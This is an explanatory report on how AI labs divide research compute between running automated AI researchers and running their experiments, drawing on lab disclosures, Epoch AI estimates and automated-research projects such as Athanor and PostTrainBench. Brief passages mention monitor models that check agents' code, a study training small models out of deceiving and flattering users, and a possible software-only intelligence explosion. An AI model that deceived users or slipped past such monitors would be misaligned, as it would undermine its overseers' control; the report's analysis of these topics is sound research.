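# How AI labs divide compute between running automated researchers and running their experiments

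## What does a lab's research compute pay for?

Research compute is the computing power that an AI lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that develops large AI models, uses to learn how to build better models. It excludes the compute used to build the models the lab releases and to run them for customers. Until recently, people had the ideas and wrote the code, and nearly all research compute went to running experiments. AI agents, which are language models that work through long tasks using tools such as a code editor and a command line, now do much of the thinking and coding too. AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI reports in *The work now within reach* that its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human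 workday by mid-August 2026, and *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company's goal is an automated AI researcher.

A lab's research now uses chips both to run AI agents and to run experiments. Research inference, written K, is the compute that runs AI models for research work such as reading, planning, coding and analysing results. Experiment compute, written E, goes to the training runs and tests that researchers, human or AI, design to learn something. K and E together make up research compute, and the inference share is the fraction that goes to K. The letters come from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which treats experiments, inference and human labour as separate inputs to research. Many writers use "compute" for either one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, uses the word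 in its model only for the chips that run automated researchers, and warns that others use it for experiments.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by running the model over large amounts of data and adjusting the weights. Inference means running a trained model, which produces text one token at a time. Chan and colleagues put one researcher's working day at about half a million tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

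The usual unit for chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which can do about a thousand trillion operations per second. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, converts other chips into H100e by raw processing speed. This suits training better than inference, where a chip has to load the model's weights from memory for each token, so memory bandwidth tends to limit speed. Dean uses a bandwidth unit to estimate how many agents a lab could run, and the inference chip that Dean imagines for 2027 equals 100 H100s in processing but 200 in bandwidth. A lab's stock of H100e is therefore only a rough guide to how much K it could provide.

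### One idea, from diagnosis to result

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) published a record of automated research, *Athanor*, that is detailed enough to follow a single idea through it. They gave each of four copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a server with eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. The copies had one goal, which was to raise the test score of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as high as possible. The campaign ran for 104 hours, and no human advised the agents on the research.

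Ten hours in, Agent 3 had a model that scored 49.7 on a suite of six tasks. It read the answers that had hit the length limit (K) and found that many were repeating themselves, including 238 of the 292 cut-off answers on logic puzzles. The agent then launched a run of reinforcement learning (E), in which the model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that score well. During the run, the agent read the model's attempts (K again) and saw after 25 steps that the repetition was as common as before.

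The model looped because, on five of the six tasks, the evaluator made it always pick the most likely next token. The training run let it pick with some randomness, which rarely caused loops, so the training meant to remove them almost never produced any. Agent 3 stopped the run, rewrote the code so that about a quarter of the attempts always used the most likely token, and started again on a rebuilt set of problems. This took a short stretch of K, then hours of E. By hour 15, the loops on a small validation set had dropped from 86 to 18. The new model later scored 57.3 on a full evaluation (E). Agent 3 wrote up the diagnosis for its teammates, and all four agents were using the fix within six hours of its first use.

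Evaluating a model and training it by reinforcement learning both involve running it to produce text, which is technically inference. This compute still belongs to E because the model producing the text is being studied, and a different model is doing the research. Evaluation took 22% of the campaign's available GPU hours, and generating samples, nearly all for later training, took another 17%.

The two kinds of work also take very different amounts of time. An agent's turn lasted 4 seconds at the median, a full evaluation 26 minutes, and a reinforcement learning job 1.6 hours. The agents spent 87% of their time waiting, and a waiting agent uses no tokens. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research taste (the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them), involves similar waiting on a smaller scale. It gives an AI researcher 40 GPU-hours on a single H100 and a tool that puts it to sleep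 until the next experiment finishes. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to K, which depends on how many tokens they use and how much compute each token takes.

Zhou and colleagues price GPU time at rental rates and Claude's tokens at list prices, and the tokens come to 9% of the total cost. The share was higher in *AlphaLab* (2026), another system of research agents, where the two costs were of the same order. More importantly, Claude ran on somebody else's chips, so letting Agent 3 think for longer cost money but took no GPU time away from its experiments. In a lab that runs its own models on its own chips, longer thinking would leave less GPU time for experiments.

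### The rest of a lab's compute

Dean divides a leading lab's compute into six uses. Two of them, "research automation" and "research experiments", are K and E under other names. The other four are training runs, synthetic data generation (using a model to write text for another model to train on), external deployment (serving customers), and monitoring (using a cheaper model to check what other models read and write).

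Experiments and training runs are less distinct than they appear in the list. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, defines the final training run as the one that produced the released version of a model, and separates it from the "derisking" runs that prepare for it. Under that definition, the same large run can count as a final training run if the lab releases the result or as an exploratory expense if the lab shelves it. Athanor had no separate final run, because the submitted model was an average of models from earlier experiments.

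The published figures don't use these categories consistently either. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use "R&D compute" for all development compute, including final runs, synthetic data and models that are never released. That is broader than research compute as defined above, though final runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use "research compute" only for experiments and count the chips that run AI researchers under inference. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on K's share of R&D spending.

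Denain and Wu measure spending, and point out that experiments tend to use their chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. In Athanor, jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, while the chips were computing for about 75%. The hours held are the better measure for the division between K and E, because a chip reserved for an experiment is unavailable to an agent even when it is idle.

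### What "fixed compute" means

Most arguments about the division hold the stock of chips fixed. Labs are buying chips as fast as they can, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. Spread evenly, a tripling over a year is about 10% a month, so the stock barely changes over the weeks that a research project takes. Chan and colleagues note that better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, whereas a lab can use an improved model for research almost immediately. A lab can also take chips away from customers or from its next big training run, but it then loses revenue or delays the run. Once it has settled how much compute goes to research, though, any chips it uses to run agents are unavailable for experiments.

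Human researchers use chips only for their experiments, so hiring more of them leaves a lab with less money but the same number of chips. Whitfill and Wu model the labs of 2014 to 2024 as trading off spending on people, at the going wage, against spending on chips, at the going rental price. Automated researchers need chips to run, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips would have to decide how many agents to run even if it had unlimited money.

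### Can thinking replace experiments?

How much a lab loses by giving chips to agents depends on whether agents can make up for the experiments it then can't run. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one readily makes up for less of the other. They are complements if more of one adds little unless the other grows too. Whitfill and Wu set out the case for each. More thought can replace experiments, since a careful researcher picks better ideas, designs better tests and gets by with smaller runs. But ideas eventually have to be tested in experiments that take a lot of compute, and thinking can't supply the results. Agent 3's fix shows some of both. Close reading of the cut-off answers led straight to the loops, which must have saved a lot of trial and error. But the first attempted fix failed, and it took a training run to find that out.

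Both inputs also have diminishing returns, with each added unit contributing less than the one before. Chan and colleagues describe two causes. Easy discoveries are made first, so sustaining the same rate of progress takes more and more research labour. Researchers working in parallel also tend to duplicate each other's work. Athanor shows both effects on a small scale. The team's best score reached 60 within the first day and rose by about seven points over the remaining three. Within the first hour, all four agents, being copies of one model, had chosen the same public dataset as their main source.

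Software efficiency, the amount of capability that a lab's methods get out of each unit of compute, has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by this efficiency, so if the trend holds, 10,000 H100e used for training next year will do what 60,000 would do with today's methods. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that if a lab's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. When the gain also reduces the compute needed to run models, the lab can run more agents on the same chips.

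This could create a loop in which agents improve the software, and the better software yields more or smarter agents, which improve it further. If each round came faster than the last with no new chips, AI progress would keep accelerating. This is called a software-only intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues think it could compress years of advances into months or less, but they list the need for experiment compute among the obstacles that might prevent it.

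### Two worries about experiments

That friction covers two separate worries that people often confuse. The first is that agents crowd out experiments, because a lab that runs more agents has fewer chips left for experiments. Dean limits the share of compute that the AI 2027 lab uses to run agents for roughly this reason, expecting that a larger share would leave the lab with abundant research labour and too little compute to test ideas. The second worry is that compute for experiments is scarce, which would be true even if agents used none. Forethought responds to a sceptic who argues that machine learning is an empirical subject, so past a certain point having more AI researchers writing up experiments makes no difference, because the chips can only run so many.

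Suppose a lab has 100,000 H100e for research and uses 20,000 of them to run agents. If the agents needed no compute, the lab could use those 20,000 for experiments, which would raise E by a quarter, from 80,000 to 100,000 H100e. In this example, ending the crowding out can't add more than that. It also wouldn't settle the scarcity question, which is whether 100,000 H100e of experiments could keep a research workforce a hundred times larger usefully busy. That question might even become more pressing, because the lab would then run as many agents as it liked.

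The two worries also have different remedies. Inference that uses less compute eases crowding out but not scarcity, while better methods for predicting large runs from small ones ease scarcity directly. People probably merge the two worries because they interact. The harder it is to replace an experiment with reasoning, the more a lab loses by giving a chip to an agent instead of an experiment.

In Athanor, agents spent 87% of the time waiting on GPUs that were almost always occupied, but the clearest limit Zhou and colleagues saw was the narrow range of ideas that four copies of one model tried. In the last two days, no step towards the winning model brought in any new training data. This was a single campaign on a small model, so we can't tell from it what limits research at a large lab. But it does mean that idle agents and busy GPUs are not enough, on their own, to show that a shortage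 of experiments is holding research back.

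## How do labs divide their compute now?

The leading labs use most of their compute for research and development rather than for customers, and only a minority of that R&D compute goes to final training runs. The split between K and E is much harder to find. OpenAI has published how fast one part of its research inference is growing, but not the size of that part. Anthropic has published a figure for a single week in July 2026, but that figure may well include more than K.

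### Final training runs and everything else

OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, of which $5 billion went to R&D and $1.8 billion to serving customers. Epoch AI estimated these figures from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September, so the last quarter is a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubles the research figure to $2 billion. It then combined training and research because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes them.

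Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training run for each major model that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the total. Epoch AI estimated that its training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges (65,000 chips for 120 days at $2 an hour) give a cost of about $375 million. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated how many operations the training took and converted that into chip-hours. All the final runs together come to about $500 million, or a tenth of R&D.

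The 10% figure is rough, but the conclusion that final runs were a minority is much safer. Even with all three inputs to the GPT-4.5 estimate at the top of their ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, under a quarter of the R&D total. According to Denain and Wu, the other 90% went to scaling experiments (which test whether an idea still works as models get bigger), synthetic data, basic research and other development work. OpenAI hasn't published the proportions.

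To check whether other companies look similar, Denain and Wu examined two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the operations behind each final run and convert them into dollars, using assumptions about rental prices and how busy the chips were. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%.

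Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is not. Denain and Wu leave the question open, which is sensible given that the data cover only three companies and have wide error bars.

The best measurements come from a much smaller project. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Development, meaning experiments, failed runs and tuning, took 82.2% of the total. It took 68.5% of the hours for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and above 91% for every stage of post-training, which turns the raw model into a useful assistant. The post-training shares were higher because the final runs were small and the team tried many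 versions of each.

| Developer | Period or model | R&D compute | Share in final runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Denain and Wu |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% | Morrison and colleagues |

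The rows are not strictly comparable. The Olmo 3 total leaves out 4.9 million hours spent generating synthetic data on a different type of chip, whereas OpenAI's R&D total includes synthetic data. Still, the shares are strikingly similar for organisations with such different budgets. The development share also seems to be rising. In earlier work that focused on pretraining, Morrison and colleagues found that development took only about half. They attribute the increase to the number of stages, each of which now needs its own experiments.

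How much a lab experiments also depends on how new the work is. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) breaks down the compute behind Moshi, a speech model, by component and training phase. The final run's share ranged from 0.9% to 15.5% and was much higher for the language model, the most standard component, than for the others. Failed runs took about a tenth of development compute, and so did ablation studies, which remove one part of a system to see how much it matters.

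The evidence for a frontier lab in 2026 is thinner but points the same way. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing. Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). In 2024, OpenAI spent a similar share on serving customers, about 26%.

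Anthropic's final training runs appear to make up a small share of that bill. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Performing 10^26 operations costs about $225 million on H100s that run at a quarter of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour each. Five such runs in half a year would cost $1.1 billion, or about an eighth of the compute bill. This estimate could be too low, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, also points out that Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26 operations.

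Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, yet calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both claims can be true if finding better algorithms takes a lot of experiments. That would also explain how a lab can spend far more on R&D than on its final training runs.

### OpenAI's 100-fold increase

None of these figures separates K from E. The closest OpenAI has come to separating them is in *GPT‑5.6* (2026), its July announcement of that family of models. It reports that over the previous six months, the share of research compute going to "internal coding inference" grew 100-fold, and the number of tokens that agents use inside the company grew about 22-fold.

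A share can't exceed 100%, so a hundredfold rise means the starting share was at most 1%. It was probably well below that, since OpenAI's experiments can't have stopped. The statement is consistent with a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.3% to 30%, and OpenAI hasn't published the starting or current share. Coding is also only part of K.

If coding inference took at most 1% of research compute at the beginning of 2026, it can hardly have taken more in 2024, when agents were much weaker. So very little of the 90% of R&D compute that OpenAI didn't use for final training runs in 2024 can have gone to coding inference.

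The compute share grew much faster than the number of tokens, which is odd. The gap is even wider than it looks, because OpenAI's total compute was growing too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts that growth at about fourfold a year, or a doubling every six months. If research's share of total compute stayed constant, the compute used for coding inference grew about 200-fold while tokens grew 22-fold. If both figures covered the same work, each token would have needed about nine times as much compute in July as in January.

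They probably don't cover the same work. OpenAI presents the numbers as evidence of growing AI use in research, sales, marketing, finance and other teams, so the token count may well cover the whole company. If researchers used a tenth of the tokens in January and everyone else's use then grew tenfold, the researchers' use would have to grow 130-fold for the total to grow 22-fold.

Compute per token may have risen as well. Agents working on long tasks have to keep a lot of text in context, so each new token takes more compute. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could generate if they all ran one large open model. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could generate 20 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could generate only 500 million, so each output token takes 40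 times as much chip time. If OpenAI counts input tokens too, the difference per token is less than threefold. Switching to larger models would have a similar effect, as would moving some coding inference from another budget into research.

Efficiency gains can't explain the gap, because they would let tokens grow faster than compute. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* describes such gains in the models, in the systems that run them, and in the harness, the software that gives an agent its tools. The most likely explanation is a difference in scope plus longer tasks, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed.

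OpenAI also reports that, while it was testing GPT-5.6 internally, the average active researcher generated more than twice as many tokens a day as at the peak for the previous model, GPT-5.5. Agents can use many tokens on bad ideas, and the company cautions that adoption figures like these don't measure research progress.

### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. "AI-driven" research and development used about 12% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July, and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

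The 12% can be read as the inference share only if "AI-driven R&D" means the compute that runs the agents. If it also includes the experiments that agents launch, K is only part of the 12%. The denominator also differs, because research compute excludes final runs. If final runs made up 15% of Anthropic's R&D compute that week, excluding them would raise the 12% to about 14%.

A rough calculation suggests that the inference-only reading implies a very large amount of inference. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. At the speeds Epoch AI estimates for a large open model, about 500 Blackwell GPUs (some 1,300 H100e) running continuously could handle all of that. Anthropic had somewhat over a million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If two-thirds of that went to R&D, 12% of the R&D share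 would be at least 80,000 H100e, or about 60 times what the Meta usage would require.

Anthropic's researchers surely use agents far more heavily than the average Meta employee, and its best models may cost several times more to run than an open model. Those two differences could explain the gap, so inference alone could still account for the 12%. But it seems more likely that some of the 12% went to experiments that agents were running.

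If OpenAI's share of coding inference was also about 12% in July, that share would have been 0.12% at the start of the year. This is plausible, but there is no reason to expect the two labs' shares to match. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if the labs coordinate to slow AI development, a step its chief executive had called for days earlier.

### Token budgets and scarce chips

Companies can limit K directly by capping what each employee spends on tokens. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 at list prices. Apple pays another company for those tokens, so the cap limits its spending. At a lab that runs its own models, a similar cap would also keep chips free for experiments.

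Chips are getting scarcer relative to demand. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to generate tokens is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand are growing about tenfold. Anthropic has responded by getting chips wherever it can. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e owned by its competitor xAI, and part of a second one. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, up from $433 million in all of 2023, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

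This shows that chips are valuable, but not whether a lab with too few of them cuts back its agents or its experiments. For Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, even the total amount of compute is uncertain, because each shares chips with the rest of its parent company. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's AI compute. Because DeepMind's total is so uncertain, outsiders have little hope of estimating its K.

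### The missing figure

Cunningham and colleagues released their review of the evidence on AI research spending two days before Anthropic published its snapshot. They cite the OpenAI, Chinese and Olmo 3 estimates for experiment compute, but no source for K's share of R&D spending. Anthropic's 12% doesn't give that share, even if all of it is K, because it is a share of compute, and R&D spending also includes salaries and data.

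A result from economics makes it possible to estimate, from K's share of spending, how much more K would add to research effort. If a lab spends its money well, the last dollar it spends on K adds as much research as the last dollar it spends on experiments or staff. Having 1% more of an input then raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. If K is 5% of spending, for example, 10% more K adds about 0.5% to research effort.

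So OpenAI's 100-fold increase matters a great deal if it ended at 20% of spending, but very little if it ended at 1%. Cunningham and colleagues assume that K's share is still small compared with the shares of staff and experiments. They calibrate their model with total research effort tripling each year, in line with the growth of staff and chips, and ignore the recent surge in K.

To replace assumptions like this one, they suggest data that labs could publish, including:

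- spending on research inference, by research area and over time
- spending on experiment compute, broken down the same way
- total R&D spending each year, with an index of how the prices of its inputs have changed
- staff numbers, split by seniority and between researchers and engineers
- spending on data
- the training compute of models released since 2024, including post-training
- the share of technical advances that AI produces, and how well AI systems do on real training problems without human help
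- revenue over time

They also propose experiments inside the labs. Ideally, labs would give research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare what they achieve, but that is expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be better evidence of whether experiments are holding research back than the spending shares are.

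Labs could probably collect the compute figures without much trouble. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log the GPU-hours of every workload and label its type, with internal inference separate from R&D. Companies would still have to separate the researchers' agents from the sales team's. The labels would also have to record what the inference was for, because generating text for reinforcement learning isn't part of K. That text generation took 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model.

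Anthropic has argued for publishing this kind of information, partly because compute is among the easiest research inputs to verify, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. But labs also have reasons to keep it private. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. A detailed breakdown of K and E would presumably raise the same concern, since it would show competitors how a leading lab uses its chips.

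## What does an automated research project cost, and how much of that is inference?

The costs of a single automated research project are easier to break down than a whole lab's, because such projects usually rent GPUs from one company and buy tokens from another, so experiments and inference are billed separately. The inference share in dollars is the token bill divided by the sum of the two bills. This differs from the share of compute, because a dollar of tokens and a dollar of GPU rental don't pay for the same amount of chip time. The dollar shares range from about 3% to 97%, depending mainly on how expensive the experiments are and which model is used as the researcher.

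*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier automated research systems, including Sakana AI's AI Scientist (2024), which took projects through to a written paper, and AlphaEvolve (2025), which used language models to evolve better algorithms. METR's RE-Bench (2024) compared agents with human experts on research engineering tasks. Agents did better than the experts on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR (2026) has since turned this pattern into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents.

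Agents have also become better at using larger budgets. In a 2025 benchmark built on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, the best agents recovered only 46% of the human speedup, even with hints. More recently, the best run in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* lasted almost nine days and closed 82% of the gap to the human record in a related contest, without internet access.

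### Projects that spend mostly on GPUs

Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has the lowest inference cost per experiment. An agent edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if it helped, and starts again. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model 11% faster to train.

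SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on several clouds, repeated the exercise with 16 GPUs and published the costs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, submitted about 910 experiments in eight hours, of which about 700 gave valid results. Inference cost about $9. Thirteen H100s at $2 an hour cost about $200, and three H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) at $2.30 an hour added about $60. Inference was therefore 3% of the total, or about one cent per experiment submitted, compared with about 29 cents for GPU time.

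Most of the money in the NanoGPT projects also goes to GPUs. METR ran six agents on the speedrun, starting from a record of about 86 seconds, and spent more than $10,000. Experiments made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and inference made up the rest. METR thinks the experiment share was high partly because of its set-up. The agents always had four H100 servers available, so they ran a lot of experiments, many of them probably unnecessary. A set-up that avoided unnecessary experiments would have a lower total cost, and inference would be a larger share of it.

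Prime Intellect gave each of its 153 runs a server with eight H200s. SkyPilot's price for such a server is $18.40 an hour, so the GPUs for the longest run, by Claude Fable 5, would cost about $3,800. If an agent used $4 of tokens an hour, as one of the Anthropic projects below reports, tokens would make up 18% of the combined GPU and token cost. For tokens to make up half, the agent would have to spend more than four times as much on them.

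### Projects that spend mostly on tokens

The experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) were much cheaper. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had to train small open models out of bad behaviour, such as deceiving or flattering users. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, and submit it for an evaluation that took about as long.

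Chen and colleagues give $4 as the API cost of an agent-hour but don't give a GPU bill, so the split takes some arithmetic:

- Five agents working for 48 hours make 240 agent-hours, which cost $960 in tokens.
- The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods per failure. At one H200-hour each for training and evaluation, that is 150 GPU-hours, or $345 at $2.30 an hour.
- Inference is then $960 out of $1,305, or 74%.

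Some campaigns stopped early because progress had stalled. But testing 150 methods at about an hour each would still take at least 150 agent-hours, so tokens would cost at least $600 and make up at least 63% of the total cost. Reserving five GPUs for the full 48 hours, including idle time, would also bring the token share down to about 63%.

The estimate has two gaps. Some of the benchmarks use another language model to grade answers, and those calls belong to E even though they appear on an API bill. Separate monitors read the agents' code before each run, and it isn't clear whether the $4 includes them. Neither gap is likely to change the conclusion that running the agents cost more than running their experiments.

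An earlier Anthropic project reported its total cost without separating inference from training, so the inference share could be large or small. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work on training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, which Anthropic says covers both tokens and model training. If each agent had a single H100 at $2 an hour, tokens would make up 91% of the cost. If tokens cost $4 an hour, as they did for Chen and colleagues, they would make up only 18%, and the remaining $18 an hour would rent nine H100s for each agent.

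### The same experiments with different models

PostTrainBench gives every agent the same experiment budget, which makes it easier to see how much the choice of agent matters. In each task, the agent has 10 hours on one H100 to improve a small model's score on a given benchmark. A full evaluation has 28 tasks, covering four models and seven benchmarks, and costs up to $840 in GPU time at $3 an hour.

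The API bill for those 28 tasks was between $600 and $750 with Claude Opus 4.6, and under $35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 21.4%, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. So inference with Opus 4.6 cost at least 17 times as much for about the same result. A high inference share can mean that an agent does a lot of reasoning about its experiments, or just that its tokens are expensive.

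When an agent stops early, inference's share of the cost depends on whether the GPU is released. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, another OpenAI model whose API bill was below $35, worked for about four hours per task on average. If the GPU is released when the agent finishes, 28 tasks cost $280 to $340 in GPU time, and inference is at most 11% of the total. If the GPU stays reserved for the full 10 hours, inference is at most 4% or 5%.

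*TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, still gives each task one GPU and 10 hours, but its comparison now includes Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the experiment budget is unchanged, any change in inference's share of the cost on this benchmark comes from the agents and their prices.

The range is wider still in *InferenceBench* (2026), where agents have two hours to make a language model run more efficiently. Twelve runs take 24 hours of H100 time, which costs $47.76. Including tokens, the total is between about $70 and $1,650, so inference accounts for 32% to 97% of the cost. Claude Opus 4.7 is at the top of that range.

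| Project | Research model | Agents and time | Chips | Inference cost | GPU cost | Inference share in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyPilot: autoresearch | Claude Code | 1 agent, 8 hours | 13 H100s and 3 H200s | $9 | $260 | 3% |
| Zhou and colleagues: Athanor | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 agents, 104 hours | 32 GPUs | 9% of total | 91% of total | 9% |
| Rank and colleagues: 28 tasks | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 1 agent per task, about 4 hours each | 1 H100 per task | Under $35 | $280–340 | Under 11% |
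| Rank and colleagues: one task | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 agent, 9.3 hours | 1 H100 | $4.62 | $23–28 | 14–17% |
| METR: NanoGPT speedrun | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and others | 6 runs | 4 H100 servers | 10–30% of total | 70–90% of total | 10–30% in most runs |
| Rank and colleagues: 28 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 agent per task, up to 10 hours each | 1 H100 per task | $600–750 | Up to $840 | At least 42% |
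| Chen and colleagues: one alignment failure | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 agents, up to 48 hours | 1 H200 per method | $600–960 | $345 | 63–74% |
| *InferenceBench*: 12 runs | Various | 1 agent per run, 2 hours each | 1 H100 | $22–1,600 | $48 | 32–97% |
| Wen and colleagues: weak-to-strong training | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 agents, 800 agent-hours | Unknown | $18,000 with GPUs | Included in the $18,000 | Unknown |

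Each project chose its own GPU rate, so H100 prices in the table range from $1.99 to $3 an hour. The choice of rate matters less than the differences between projects. Pricing PostTrainBench at $2 an hour instead of $3 would raise the inference share for Opus 4.6 from 42% to 52% at the low end of its token bill.

Cheaper inference doesn't save much money when GPUs make up most of the cost. Free tokens would have cut the cost of most of METR's runs by only 10% to 30%. Inference was most of the cost of running Chen and colleagues' agents, and free tokens would have cut the total by about two-thirds.

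### What moves the share

Inference's share of the cost changes when an agent runs more experiments per decision. Trying more ideas doesn't change the share by itself, because each idea needs both thinking and an experiment. With one GPU, an autoresearch agent reads a result, plans the next change and waits five minutes for the experiment to run. With 16 GPUs, the SkyPilot agent launched 10 to 13 experiments at a time, such as six model widths in one batch, and then read all the results together.

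The parallel search was faster but used more GPU time. SkyPilot estimates that a single GPU would have needed about 72 hours to reach the result that 16 GPUs reached in eight, so the parallel search used 128 GPU-hours instead of about 72. It therefore spent more on experiments and probably less on inference, both of which lower the inference share.

Checking results also lowers inference's share of the cost, because repeating a run uses as much GPU time as the first run but requires hardly any new reasoning from the agent. In Prime Intellect's contest, an agent can claim a record only after training the same recipe eight times, since random variation between runs can look like progress. The stronger models tested borderline ideas on three runs and completed all eight only when the evidence justified it.

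Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks before it acts, has the opposite effect. Rank and colleagues tested two OpenAI models at medium and high effort. GPT-5.3 Codex used 10.6 million tokens per task and worked for 53 minutes at medium effort, compared with 29.1 million tokens and 99 minutes at high effort. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used about twice as many tokens and took a third longer at high effort. Tokens per hour of GPU time rose by almost half for both models. Higher effort raised GPT-5.3 Codex's score from 13.8% to 17.8%, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max did slightly worse, perhaps because it filled its context window and had to summarise its own history more often.

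### Repeated context and caching

Most of the tokens in a long agent run are repeated input, because on each turn the model has to process the whole conversation so far, including files and experiment logs. Caching saves the results of that processing so that the model doesn't have to redo it on the next turn. In July 2026, OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading a token from the cache cost 90% less than ordinary input, and writing one to the cache cost 25% more.

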